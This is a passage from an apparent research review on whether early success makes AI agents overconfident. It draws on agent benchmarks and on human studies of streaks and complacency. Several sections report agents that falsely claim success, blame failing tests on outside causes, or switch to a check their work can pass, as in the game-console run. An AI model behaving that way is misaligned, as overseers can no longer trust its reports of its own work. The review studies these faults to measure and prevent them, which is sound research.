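Several other results suggest that the agents were copying. They repeated details that the task left open, such as the format of the start time. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a check of the stored result, 84% of agents made the same check after their first change to the new task, and 88% succeeded. When the researchers removed the check from the hand-written history, these figures fell to 17% and 58%. Both histories showed a task that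 had apparently gone well, so the effect of a record of success on checking depends on what else the record contains.

If experience had made agents less cautious in general, they should also have checked their finished work less often, but the rates were similar. In the tests with incomplete documentation, 33% of agents without experience looked at the stored result after their first change, compared with 32% of those with valid experience and 30% of those with out-of-date experience. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the models had fixed habits. With out-of-date experience, Qwen3.8-Flash always checked and three of the others almost never did, which left little room for experience to have an effect.

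But copying doesn't fully explain the results. When the system prompt told agents to read the documentation before making changes, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% did so in the final one. An agent that copied its whole earlier procedure would have read the documentation again. By contrast, when the system prompt told agents to check the stored result, 92% did so in the final task.

One explanation for both results is that what an agent learns from documentation seems reusable, whereas checking one event doesn't show whether the next one is right. In its reasoning, GLM-5.3-Flash considered searching again but decided that it "already" knew the format from its previous search. In another run, GLM noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before. These agents seem to have wrongly believed that the tool was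 unchanged, which is different from overestimating their own ability or their chance of finishing.

Xu and colleagues didn't ask the agents how confident they were, and say they haven't established why the agents stop checking. They discarded every earlier attempt that failed, so each agent with experience had a success, a worked example to copy and knowledge of the interface. Their design can't separate the effect of success from the effects of the other two.

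An additional arm could separate copying from confidence. The agent would complete ten mail tasks before its first calendar task, so it would have a record of success but no calendar call to copy. A comparison arm would use the same ten mail tasks with their outcomes hidden, which would keep the two conversations about equally long. The calendar task should involve a number whose meaning appears only in the documentation, because 70% of agents without experience look that up, so the rate could rise or fall. If agents looked it up less often after visible successes, copying couldn't explain the difference. Asking a separate copy of the agent for its confidence just before the first change would show whether confidence had also risen.

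### Skipped checks and fixed routines

Agents often skip checks even when they have had no earlier success. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated applications such as a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading program. The agents tended to assume that everything started out empty. In one example, the agent added an item to a shopping cart and checked out without noticing that the cart already contained a banana. The researchers call this overconfidence, but it occurs from the first steps, before the agent has achieved anything.

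Agents also accept bad results from tools they have not used successfully before. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false answers in web search results, and 14 models repeated the false answer in 68% of cases on average. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or mentioned the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one. A log with few checks is therefore weak evidence that success made an agent complacent, unless a comparison shows that the agent would have checked more without the earlier success.

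A related problem is that agents can stick to fixed routines even when failures are visible. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three groups of equivalent scheduling tools. Only one group worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session, but stayed the same in a control condition. The agents could learn which group was working from whether their calls succeeded.

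Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed the work in 80% of turns when the second reliable group stayed in use, but in 39% when the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 completed it in 98% and 87% of turns, mainly because it kept calling several groups at once. This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. But Ye measured which tools were chosen, so the results don't show whether the agents checked less or felt surer of success.

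### What agents check when they can't check everything

Earlier success might also affect which things an agent checks. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied this choice by giving agents six short memories from an earlier period and letting them inspect the source records behind only two. In the main scenario, according to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company shouldn't use it again. A newer record withdrew this ban, but the agent could learn this only by using one of its two checks on that memory.

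Agents checked the critical memory in about 20% of episodes, less than the 33% expected if they had picked at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban and the bad result with neutral text, they checked it in 67%. With the outdated ban in place, 77% of decisions followed it. Yet agents readily accepted the correction when they saw it. When one of the same two checks was used on the critical memory, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

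The number of checks mattered a great deal:

| Checks allowed | Agents that checked the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

So the agents considered the ban worth checking but gave it low priority. Adding the dates of the latest source records didn't help, but adding a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options did. In a version with three such memories, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. This result may overstate the rule's benefit, since the outdated ban was on the most tempting option. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) finds that the form of such guidance also affects what agents check. Naming a record by its identifier has a different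 effect from giving a reason that picks out the same record.

These agents inherited their memories rather than earning them through their own successes. They also used every check they had in the main experiment, so there is no sign that they checked less overall. The risk for a working agent is that it checks the wrong things. In earlier work with the same scenario, Nakayashiki found that agents concentrate their checks on memories that support their current plan. An agent's own successes usually support its plan, so it might check them *more* than its untested assumptions. With time for two more tests, the agent with the login patch could rerun the login test it had already passed and never try a password reset.

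To study the effect of success, a researcher could describe the same six memories to the agent either as results it had confirmed itself or as unverified notes. It is reasonable for the agent to give confirmed results lower priority for checking, so the experiment would need to make some confirmations unreliable and tell the agent how often they are wrong.

### Asking for help

An agent that overestimates its chances may also ask for help too late. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. In theory and in simulations, the method works only if the estimate is well calibrated.

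In the earlier example of ten subgoals with weak checks, suppose handing over is worthwhile whenever the chance of finishing correctly is below 0.7. After seven passes, an agent that takes each pass as proof puts its chance at 0.73 and stops considering a handover, although the correct probability is 0.50.

However, a fall in requests for help isn't necessarily a fault. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a model in which an agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it or interrupt a busy person. If a search succeeds, the agent has no reason to ask. Once the agent has done all the work it can without the information, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have failed.

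Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions, reports that the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This comparison is between tasks, so it doesn't show how the rate changes during a task.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded when agents ask the user questions. They removed necessary information from simulated office tasks and ran three models through 100 sessions each, with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run, and Claude 50%.

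That is late for some kinds of information. In a separate test with short tool-use tasks, the researchers supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points. When the agent learned the goal after 10% of the run, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 0.78, compared with 0.44 when it learned the goal halfway through and 0.40 when it never learned it.

Across the sessions with questions, 72% of first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through, so few came late in a run. This doesn't establish that agents grew complacent, because agents that had already asked could not ask a first question again, and others may have found the information themselves or committed to a guess. The timings also don't show whether the work had been going well before the agent asked.

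Agents can also fail to ask for help when they are plainly stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added faults to the environments of solvable coding tasks, such as source files that the agent couldn't edit. They marked when the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. With faults of this kind, eight models reached that point after 7.5 steps on average, then made 39 more tool calls. In 34.0% of runs, they continued until they reached a limit, usually the 80-step budget.

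Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut that share to 6.7%. The effect differed greatly between models. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit far less often, while Qwen3-Coder-30B handed over in only 19.7% of the runs that called for it. Ten of the handovers were unnecessary because trying again would have solved the problem.

This persistence is hard to attribute to earlier success, since most of these agents hit the fault before they had achieved much. They may persist because their training rewards finishing tasks, as Chen and colleagues suggest, and because they have no obvious way to hand the task over. One pair of faults in the benchmark is closer to the comparison we need. In one, the agent loses access to its working environment early, and in the other, after editing the code. But an edit isn't a confirmed success, and the right response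 also differs, because an agent with a finished edit can submit it and say it is untested.

None of these studies varies an agent's earlier success and then counts its requests for help, and no other known experiment does. A researcher could do this by adapting the proposed experiment with the half-finished login patch. The remaining work would include a decision that only the maintainer can make, such as whether password-reset links sent before the update should still work. Passing tests on the login page are not evidence of what the maintainer wants, so they shouldn't make a rational agent ask less often.

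As before, copies of the agent would differ only in the record they saw. One record would show that the earlier tests passed at the first attempt, another that they passed after several failures, and a third would leave out the results. Half of the runs in each group would reach the maintainer's decision after five steps and half after thirty, to separate the effect of success from the effect of time. The experiment would also need runs in which the instructions already settle the matter, to distinguish an agent that asks fewer useful questions from one that asks fewer unnecessary ones. If 52% of agents normally asked, the experiment would need roughly 270 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%.

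## Records of agents that stop early and report success

Xu and colleagues produced false reports of success by secretly changing a tool. Agents also stop too soon and wrongly report success in ordinary benchmark runs, where nobody has interfered with their history. Stopping too soon and wrongly reporting success are separate faults, because an agent can stop with work unfinished and say so.

### Stopping with work unfinished

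Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, ran 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline, with a limit of 90 minutes. Each task's score runs from 0 to 1 depending on how much of it the agent completed, and a run passes at 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs passed. Most of the others ran out of time, but in 124 the agent stopped by itself. (The published breakdown covers 660 failed runs, although 732 runs didn't pass, so the true number could be higher.)

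The researchers define a false finish as a failed run that the agent ends on its own with a score of at least 0.75. They found 14. Half came from one task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because these models all stopped at nearly the same point, the cause is more likely to be something in the task than in each run's history.

This definition depends on the agent's score, not on what the agent believed. Among runs that the agents ended themselves, the average score was 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3 and 0.11 for Kimi K2.6. An agent that stops at 0.11 may have given up, or it may think it has finished, in which case it would be more overconfident than an agent that stops at 0.85. The count of 14 leaves out both cases, so it is a poor measure of how often overconfidence ends a run.

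*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) recorded both when agents stopped and what they reported. Fourteen models each acted as a patient advocate in 47 simulated cases, running each case three times. In one real case behind the benchmark, the advocate had to find out which insurer would pay for a patient's walker, obtain a prescription and place the order. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. The agent itself closed the case in 744 of these, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions.

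Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result then classified the agents' closing summaries. They found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were wrong. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 30%. These figures are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But agents finished early 744 times, so about two-thirds or more of the early finishes didn't include a clear false claim. Many summaries listed some work as done and some as still open.

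When the researchers gave two of the models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. These models could do the work once they knew what it involved, so many of the early finishes may come from agents that never discovered a necessary step. Even so, an agent that can't tell what remains shouldn't be sure that it has finished.

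### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent's last message claimed something that hadn't happened, such as a refund. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and the remaining messages were ambiguous. By the same count, 22% of the incomplete patient-advocacy runs had a clear false claim.

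False success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It also varied by setting, making up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but 3% for the telephone company, where the simulated customer could also check whether the repair had worked. This suggests that an independent check discourages false reports, but Advani notes that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

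Advani also analysed AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, using runs by older models such as GPT-4o. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded "success". The share was 88% on the easiest tasks, 76% on the middle level and 70% on the hardest.

The AppWorld result is weak evidence for or against drift. It might seem to count against drift, because easy tasks usually give an agent fewer early successes to become overconfident about, but the same pattern could appear without any bias. Suppose an agent knows only how hard a task is, and correctly believes that it completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If it always reports the more likely outcome, it will report success on every easy task it fails and on no hard task.

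Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read the final reports that the model Kimi K3 wrote as an agent in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent failed 45 of 63 hard command-line tasks. It wrote a final report in 35 of those failures, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In three of these cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, and its work later failed the grader's tests on the same point.

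The result covers only one model in one harness. The review covered only failed runs, so it can't show whether reports after successful runs read differently. The harness prompts the model to re-check every stated requirement before finishing, which may have influenced the wording of the reports.

In one of the failed runs, the agent had to design a game console whose simulated video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. It didn't have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare with. Genuine repairs cut the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. The agent then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, got a mismatch of zero and took this as proof that the design was correct. When the harness prompted it to re-check, the agent repeated the same comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In another harness,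 the same AI model removed the remaining defect and passed.

This run resembles drift, since the agent made real progress before it reached the false conclusion. But the agent kept checking its work, and it changed the check to one that the work could pass.

### How much agents test, and how well

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software issues. The agents spent between 0.1% and 39% of their steps on validation, mostly running tests. Those that validated more tended to resolve more issues, with a correlation of 0.50, but one agent was a large exception and resolved 78% of issues with almost no validation. The correlation doesn't show that the tests helped, because better models may both test more and write better code.

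The same study compared six of the agents on small and large fixes. The strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation and the weak ones 12% to 19%, whatever the size of the fix. How much an agent tests therefore seems to depend more on the agent than on the task. But these percentages cover whole runs, so an agent could still test less as a run goes on.

Agents with equally good results can have different habits. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved almost the same share of issues. The two agents in every pair differed clearly in at least one of three measures: number of actions, share of exploration or number of test runs. Habits also depend on the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed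 its changes after its last edit in 13% of runs at the lowest setting and 67% at the highest.

More checking doesn't reliably bring better results. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels. On a sample of software issues, all eight checked their work more at the highest level than at the lowest, whether they passed the task at both levels or failed it at both. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both levels, it averaged 6.6 checks at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest.

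Those extra checks either weren't needed or didn't turn a failure into a success. But this comparison leaves out every task whose result changed with effort, which are the tasks where a check could have made the difference. Higher effort often raised the number of tasks solved, but not always. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at the "high" setting and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed. With only one run per task at each level, chance could explain such a small drop. Effort also changes how a model plans and reasons, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of checking.

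*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of agents' tests. Ten agents, including some based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The researchers graded every stage with hidden tests but never told the agents the results.

Three models labelled each stage with the strongest final check the agent had run: relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check, a build only, or nothing. They also labelled why the agent stopped, such as a successful check, no check, or a failed check that it dismissed or ignored. A human reviewer examined a sample of 180 stages and agreed with 97% of the labels for final checks and 92% of the labels for stopping.

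The agent's last test passed in 74% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. The tests' coverage of the requirements mattered somewhat more. When agents worked on the same stage of the same feature, 50.4% succeeded if their tests covered every requirement, compared with 38.5% if the tests covered only some.

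In 367 stages the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of those the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had run the same test in only 23 of them on the stage's starting code, which would have shown whether that was true.

Defects inherited from earlier stages contributed to 73% of failures in later stages. The agent passed the hidden tests 70% of the time after a stage it had passed and 23% of the time after one it had failed. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When it did notice, it usually repaired the error.

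These records closely resemble the earlier example of the agent that takes weak checks at face value and grows overconfident even though it tests as much as before. The study measured testing, not confidence, so it shows the conditions for this kind of overconfidence but doesn't show that the agents became overconfident.

Two other results are weak evidence that success doesn't make agents careless. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, both after stages it had passed and after stages it had failed. But the agents almost never knew that a stage had failed, so they probably took both kinds of stage for successes. Among runs with no failures so far, the share that passed the next stage stayed between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend. However, the runs that got far without a failure came disproportionately from strong agents and easy features, which could hide a moderate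 decline.

### Other explanations for a false finish

We would expect an agent that has grown overconfident through early success to report success before finishing the task, but there are at least four other explanations for this behavior.

An agent may stop early and report success because its checks are weak. The agent that designed the game console kept checking to the end, and most of the agents in FEATUREARC tested their work before moving on. This explanation competes with the claim that success makes agents check less, but it is compatible with confidence drifting upward, because an agent that trusts weak checks will grow more confident for that reason alone.

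The task may contain requirements that the agent couldn't see. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, most of the score comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as files with renamed fields or missing values. An agent that has passed every visible test might reasonably stop there. Hidden requirements explain much less in FEATUREARC. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. For each stage, they traced the first expectation that the agent's code had missed. The written specifications stated it in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. The researchers had already removed tasks that tested unspecified behaviour, so other benchmarks may be less fair.

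Training may also reward a model for finishing, or for finishing quickly. Sun and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget, and that Inkling's training penalised every token. A model trained this way might stop early even when it had doubts. None of these studies tests whether such penalties cause models to report success before the task is done.

Finally, the agent may have been overconfident from the first step. The estimators in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were far too optimistic before the work began. An agent this overconfident at the start could check too little throughout, even if early success did not raise its confidence. The fixed testing habits that Mehtiyev and Assunção found would fit this explanation.

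### Separating the explanations with existing logs

Researchers could test these explanations on existing runs. For each subgoal, they would record how many earlier subgoals had passed the agent's own tests, whether the agent tested the current one after its last edit, and whether the work was correct. They would then compare how often agents tested their work after no passes, one pass, two passes and so on.

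| Explanation | Rate of checking as passes accumulate | Other signs in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Success makes the agent careless | Falls | More errors go unnoticed after a run of passes |
| Weak checks | Stays level | The agent's tests pass on work that fails hidden tests |
| Hidden requirements | Stays level | Different models miss the same unstated requirement |
| Training to finish | Falls near the end, whatever the earlier results | The agent also stops after visible failures |
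| Overconfidence from the start | Low from the first subgoal | Errors go unnoticed early as well as late |

The comparison has to stay within one agent, because pooling data from different agents could hide a real fall in validation. Suppose a strong agent always spends 36% of its steps on validation and a weak one always spends 15%. If the strong agent produces 80% of the runs with three straight passes and 20% of the runs with none, validation will average 32% of steps in the first group and 19% in the second. Validation would seem to rise with success although neither agent had changed.

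A comparison of runs also has to hold task difficulty fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each of their 19 agents took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same issue, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. The agents had failed more often on hard issues, which take more steps anyway.

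The best data would be repeated runs of one agent on one task, where chance alone makes the early tests go well in some runs and badly in others. Badertdinov and Golubev have five runs per task for many agents, and they released part of their labelled data and the program that labels each action. Their labels already mark runs in which the agent changed files but no project test passed afterwards. The labels don't cover informal checks, such as a short script that reproduces the bug, so some careful agents would look careless.

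FEATUREARC has ready-made subgoals and hidden results for each, but agents ended only 367 of its 2,630 stages on a failing test, and they explained most of those failures away. That leaves few runs in which an agent clearly believed an earlier stage had gone badly.

When an agent's tests pass at the first attempt, its code may be better than in the same agent's other runs of the same task, and so need less checking. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping only runs in which the earlier work was correct, and comparing those that passed at once with those that passed after several failures. If the agent checked less after passing at once, the appearance of success would be a more likely cause. But the agent might also have checked more after failures because it had good reason to be careful with code it had just repaired. Most logs also contain no confidence estimates, so to measure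 the overconfidence gap, researchers would have to run the agents again or ask a fresh copy of the model to judge each record.

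## Studies of people after a run of success

Few agent logs show whether success made the agent more confident, but psychologists and economists have studied this in people for about forty years. Much of their work concerns streaks in sport and gambling, where successes are easy to count. One of the best-known results rested on a statistical mistake that anyone analysing agent logs could repeat.

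### The hot hand

Many basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. If they are right, a player would be right to grow more confident after a run of successes. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested the idea on 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most players took 100 shots, from a distance at which they would make about half. They made 49% of the shots that followed at least three hits in a row and 45% of those that followed at least three misses. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, which remained the standard view for three decades.

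Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found a flaw in the method, which they explain with three flips of a fair coin. Someone writes down the result of each flip that comes straight after a head, then works out the share of heads among the results written down. Eight sequences are equally likely:

| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | none |
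| TTH | none | none |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences have a share of heads, and the average of the six is 5/12, not 1/2, even though earlier flips don't affect later ones and exactly four of the eight results in the middle column are heads. The average is too low because every sequence counts equally, however many results it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but has the same weight as HTT, which contributes one tail.

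Because of the same bias, a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand will, on average, have a success rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. The small positive difference in the 1985 data was therefore a sign of streaks. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias player by player, the average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season had a success rate 12 percentage points above the median shooter's. They found a similar result when they compared each player's record with random reorderings of the same hits and misses, which avoids the bias. In other shooting experiments and contests, the corrected differences ranged from 4 to 18 percentage points.

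It is still unclear how common or how strong the hot hand is. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2021) corrected for the 26 chances of a fluke that come from testing 26 players. After that correction, only one player's record stood out. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They also calculated that the four controlled shooting experiments were too small to reliably detect streakiness of a plausible size.

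People might also overestimate the strength of the hot hand. *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (Franco, 2008) reports that when the 1985 researchers asked fans about a player who makes half his shots, the fans put his chances at 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. That 19-point gap is larger than the corrected 13, even though one hit is weaker evidence of a hot hand than three. But the fans were judging an imaginary player, and Ritzwoller and Romano argue that no available measure of belief can be compared directly with measured streaks.

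A researcher could make the 1985 mistake with agent logs. Suppose an agent attempts ten equally hard subgoals in every episode, passes each with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier results, and continues after failures. For each episode, the researcher calculates the share of subgoals passed among those that follow a pass, then averages these shares across episodes. The result will be about 45%, which wrongly suggests that success makes the agent worse. Pooling the subgoals from all episodes nearly removes the bias, but it mixes strong agents with weak ones. Comparing each episode with random reorderings of its results avoids both problems, provided the subgoals are about equally hard.

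### Confidence in one's own predictions

The human counterpart of upward drift is a person who becomes too sure of their *own* next success, whereas a fan who expects a player to stay hot is predicting someone else's. Ayton and Fischer (2004), in *The hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy*, studied both kinds of belief at once. Volunteers predicted whether a simulated roulette wheel would stop on red or blue and rated their confidence in each prediction.

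The longer one colour kept coming up, the less people expected it again. According to Franco's summary, about 46% of them predicted the same colour after a run of three, and 40% after a run of five. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance must soon even things out. But people's confidence rose with the number of predictions they had just got right. The wheel was random, so a run of correct predictions gave them no reason to be more confident about the next one. This makes the result better evidence of bias than the basketball data, where real streaks might justify some of people's belief in them.

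Ayton and Fischer suggest that people learn both expectations from experience. Human performance often does come in streaks, while many natural events balance out, as when drawing red cards from a pack leaves fewer red cards to draw. People then expect a streak in their own predictions to continue and a streak on the wheel to end. This account fits a study by Burns and Corpus, which Franco also reports, in which people put the chance that a streak would continue at 55% when it came from a competition and 45% when it came from an obviously random process.

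In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) looked for a similar effect in people's behavior. Students flew a simulated drone over ten road junctions and could take up to eight photos at each. The first photo always added information and each later one had an even chance of adding more, but the gains shrank. Every flight also carried a 2% risk of a crash, which would lose the pilot 400 points. A pilot who had collected 70 points at a junction should have moved on, because another photo would add 5 points on average and the crash risk would take away 8.

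Pilots who reached 70 points through three gains in a row flew on in 70 of 84 cases (83%). At all other junctions, pilots flew on past the target in 123 of 260 cases (47%). Protte and colleagues take the difference as evidence of a hot-hand fallacy, but the comparison is unfair because every pilot in the first group had reached 70 points, while many in the second had stopped earlier and so couldn't overshoot. On average, pilots stopped too early at 31% of their junctions. If that share held over all 344 junctions, pilots who reached 70 points without the streak flew on about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because the published average gives each pilot equal weight, but it suggests that the streak had little effect.

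### Forecasters and traders

Professionals have more experience and more at stake than students in a laboratory. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) studied analysts who predict companies' earnings. When analysts had been more accurate than the median for four quarters, their next prediction tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus of other analysts.

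*Overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 2012) describes a later study by Hilary and Hsu of 5,768 forecasts that managers issued about their own firms between 1994 and 2007. Managers who had made a series of accurate forecasts were more likely to make a less accurate one next. Hilary and Hsu think these managers attributed too much of their success to skill, and then relied too heavily on private information and too little on market prices and analysts' forecasts.

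We would expect some decline after a good run, because good runs are partly luck. But the end of a lucky run wouldn't by itself move an analyst's forecasts away from everyone else's, so the distance from the consensus is stronger evidence of overconfidence. Both studies still infer overconfidence from the forecasts, however, and an analyst with a strong record may instead make bold forecasts because a mistake is less likely to ruin their reputation than a less successful colleague's.

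Economists call the suspected cause self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting one's successes to ability and blaming one's failures on circumstances. In Gervais and Odean's 2001 model of financial markets, traders learn about their ability from their own results but give it too much credit for their successes.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the bias. A trader starts by considering every success rate equally likely, then wins five trades and loses five. The trader should estimate a success rate of 6/12, or 0.50, but one who counts each win twice will estimate 11/17, or 0.65. After five wins and no losses, the correct estimate is 0.86 and the biased one is 0.92. The bias therefore distorts the estimate more after a mixed record than after an unbroken run of wins, and an experiment that showed people only perfect streaks could easily fail to detect it.

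The evidence for self-attribution bias is mixed. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) cites a survey of German stock-market forecasters by Deaves and colleagues that did not confirm that success affects confidence more than failure does. The paper also describes how a study could find such a difference where none exists. If people may leave after a failure, those who lose the most confidence will tend to leave, and failure will seem to have little effect on the confidence of those who stay. An AI agent that hands over its task or gives up when its confidence collapses would distort its logs in the same way.

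### A success followed by harder tasks

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a long agent task, because people had to pass an easy stage before facing harder ones. The 410 participants, in Paris and Montreal, solved anagrams at three levels. The easy level had nine rounds of six anagrams, and participants needed 36 correct answers to pass. Those who passed could leave with €10 or try the middle level, which paid €14 for a pass and €4 for a failure. Those who passed the middle level faced a similar choice about the hardest one. Participants estimated their chances at each level before starting and again after four rounds, and those who chose to continue gave new estimates before the middle level.

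They were underconfident about the easy level, which 87% passed although the average estimate was 77%. They were far too confident about the harder ones. Half of the participants had no choice over how steeply the difficulty would rise, and the published figures for them allow a before-and-after comparison for the middle level:

| | Mean confidence | Share who passed the middle level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
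| Everyone, before starting | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Those who passed the easy level and continued | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People's chances were better after the first success, but their confidence was no higher. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues conclude that confidence rose less than it should have. On this evidence, people are less overconfident after an early success.

Most of the improvement, though, occurred because the people who took their €10 and left were mostly weaker players. Passing a level that 87% of people pass multiplies the chance of passing the next by only 1/0.87, which accounts for a rise from 25% to 28%, out of the full rise to 37%. After the researchers adjusted for ability, participants who continued were about as confident as they had been at the start. Their confidence should have risen by about three points, so they underreacted only slightly.

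The participants who only just passed fit the idea of drift better. Some reached 36 correct answers in the sixth round and others in the ninth. With other measures of performance held equal, each extra round was associated with a rise of 2.4 points in confidence about the middle level and a fall of 11.5 points in the actual chance of passing it. These participants seem to have found a narrow pass encouraging, although it was a bad sign. Their confidence may also have been recovering, since average confidence had dropped during the first four rounds.

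Among people who went on to the middle level, those who were overconfident failed more often. For 36%, their own estimates favoured continuing but a prediction based on their performance favoured stopping. Of this group, 91% failed, compared with 52% of those for whom both the estimates and the prediction favoured continuing.

The researchers explain the results without self-attribution bias. In their model, people update their beliefs sensibly, but doubt acts as extra evidence against whatever they currently expect. Stated confidence is μ × (honest estimate) + (1 − μ) × D, where D is 0 for a person who expects to pass, because they think of failing, and 1 for a person who expects to fail, because they think of passing. At the hardest level, the weakest third of participants had about a 1% chance of passing. With μ at 0.667, the formula gives 0.667 × 0.01 + 0.333, or 34%, which matches the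 confidence these participants reported. The researchers chose μ to produce that match, so it isn't a test of the model.

If the model is right, people are most overconfident on the hardest work. An agent with the same tendency would grow more overconfident during any task whose later subgoals were harder than its early ones, even if early success had no effect on the agent's confidence.

### Checking less

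People can also become less careful without becoming more confident. One example is the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking to a familiar method. In Luchins's 1942 experiments, people had to measure out a set amount of water with three jars. The solution to several problems in a row was to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, this leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in the second jar.

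In a later problem, people had to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring out 3 is much easier. People who had practised the long method often missed the short one, while people without the practice usually found it. Agents in the experiments by Xu and colleagues behaved in much the same way when they kept using a calendar's old field name after it had changed.

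Automation complacency is a similar tendency in people who supervise machines. Once a system has proved reliable, they check it less than the remaining risk justifies. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview in which one user of AI systems described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it to run on its own once it was doing well.

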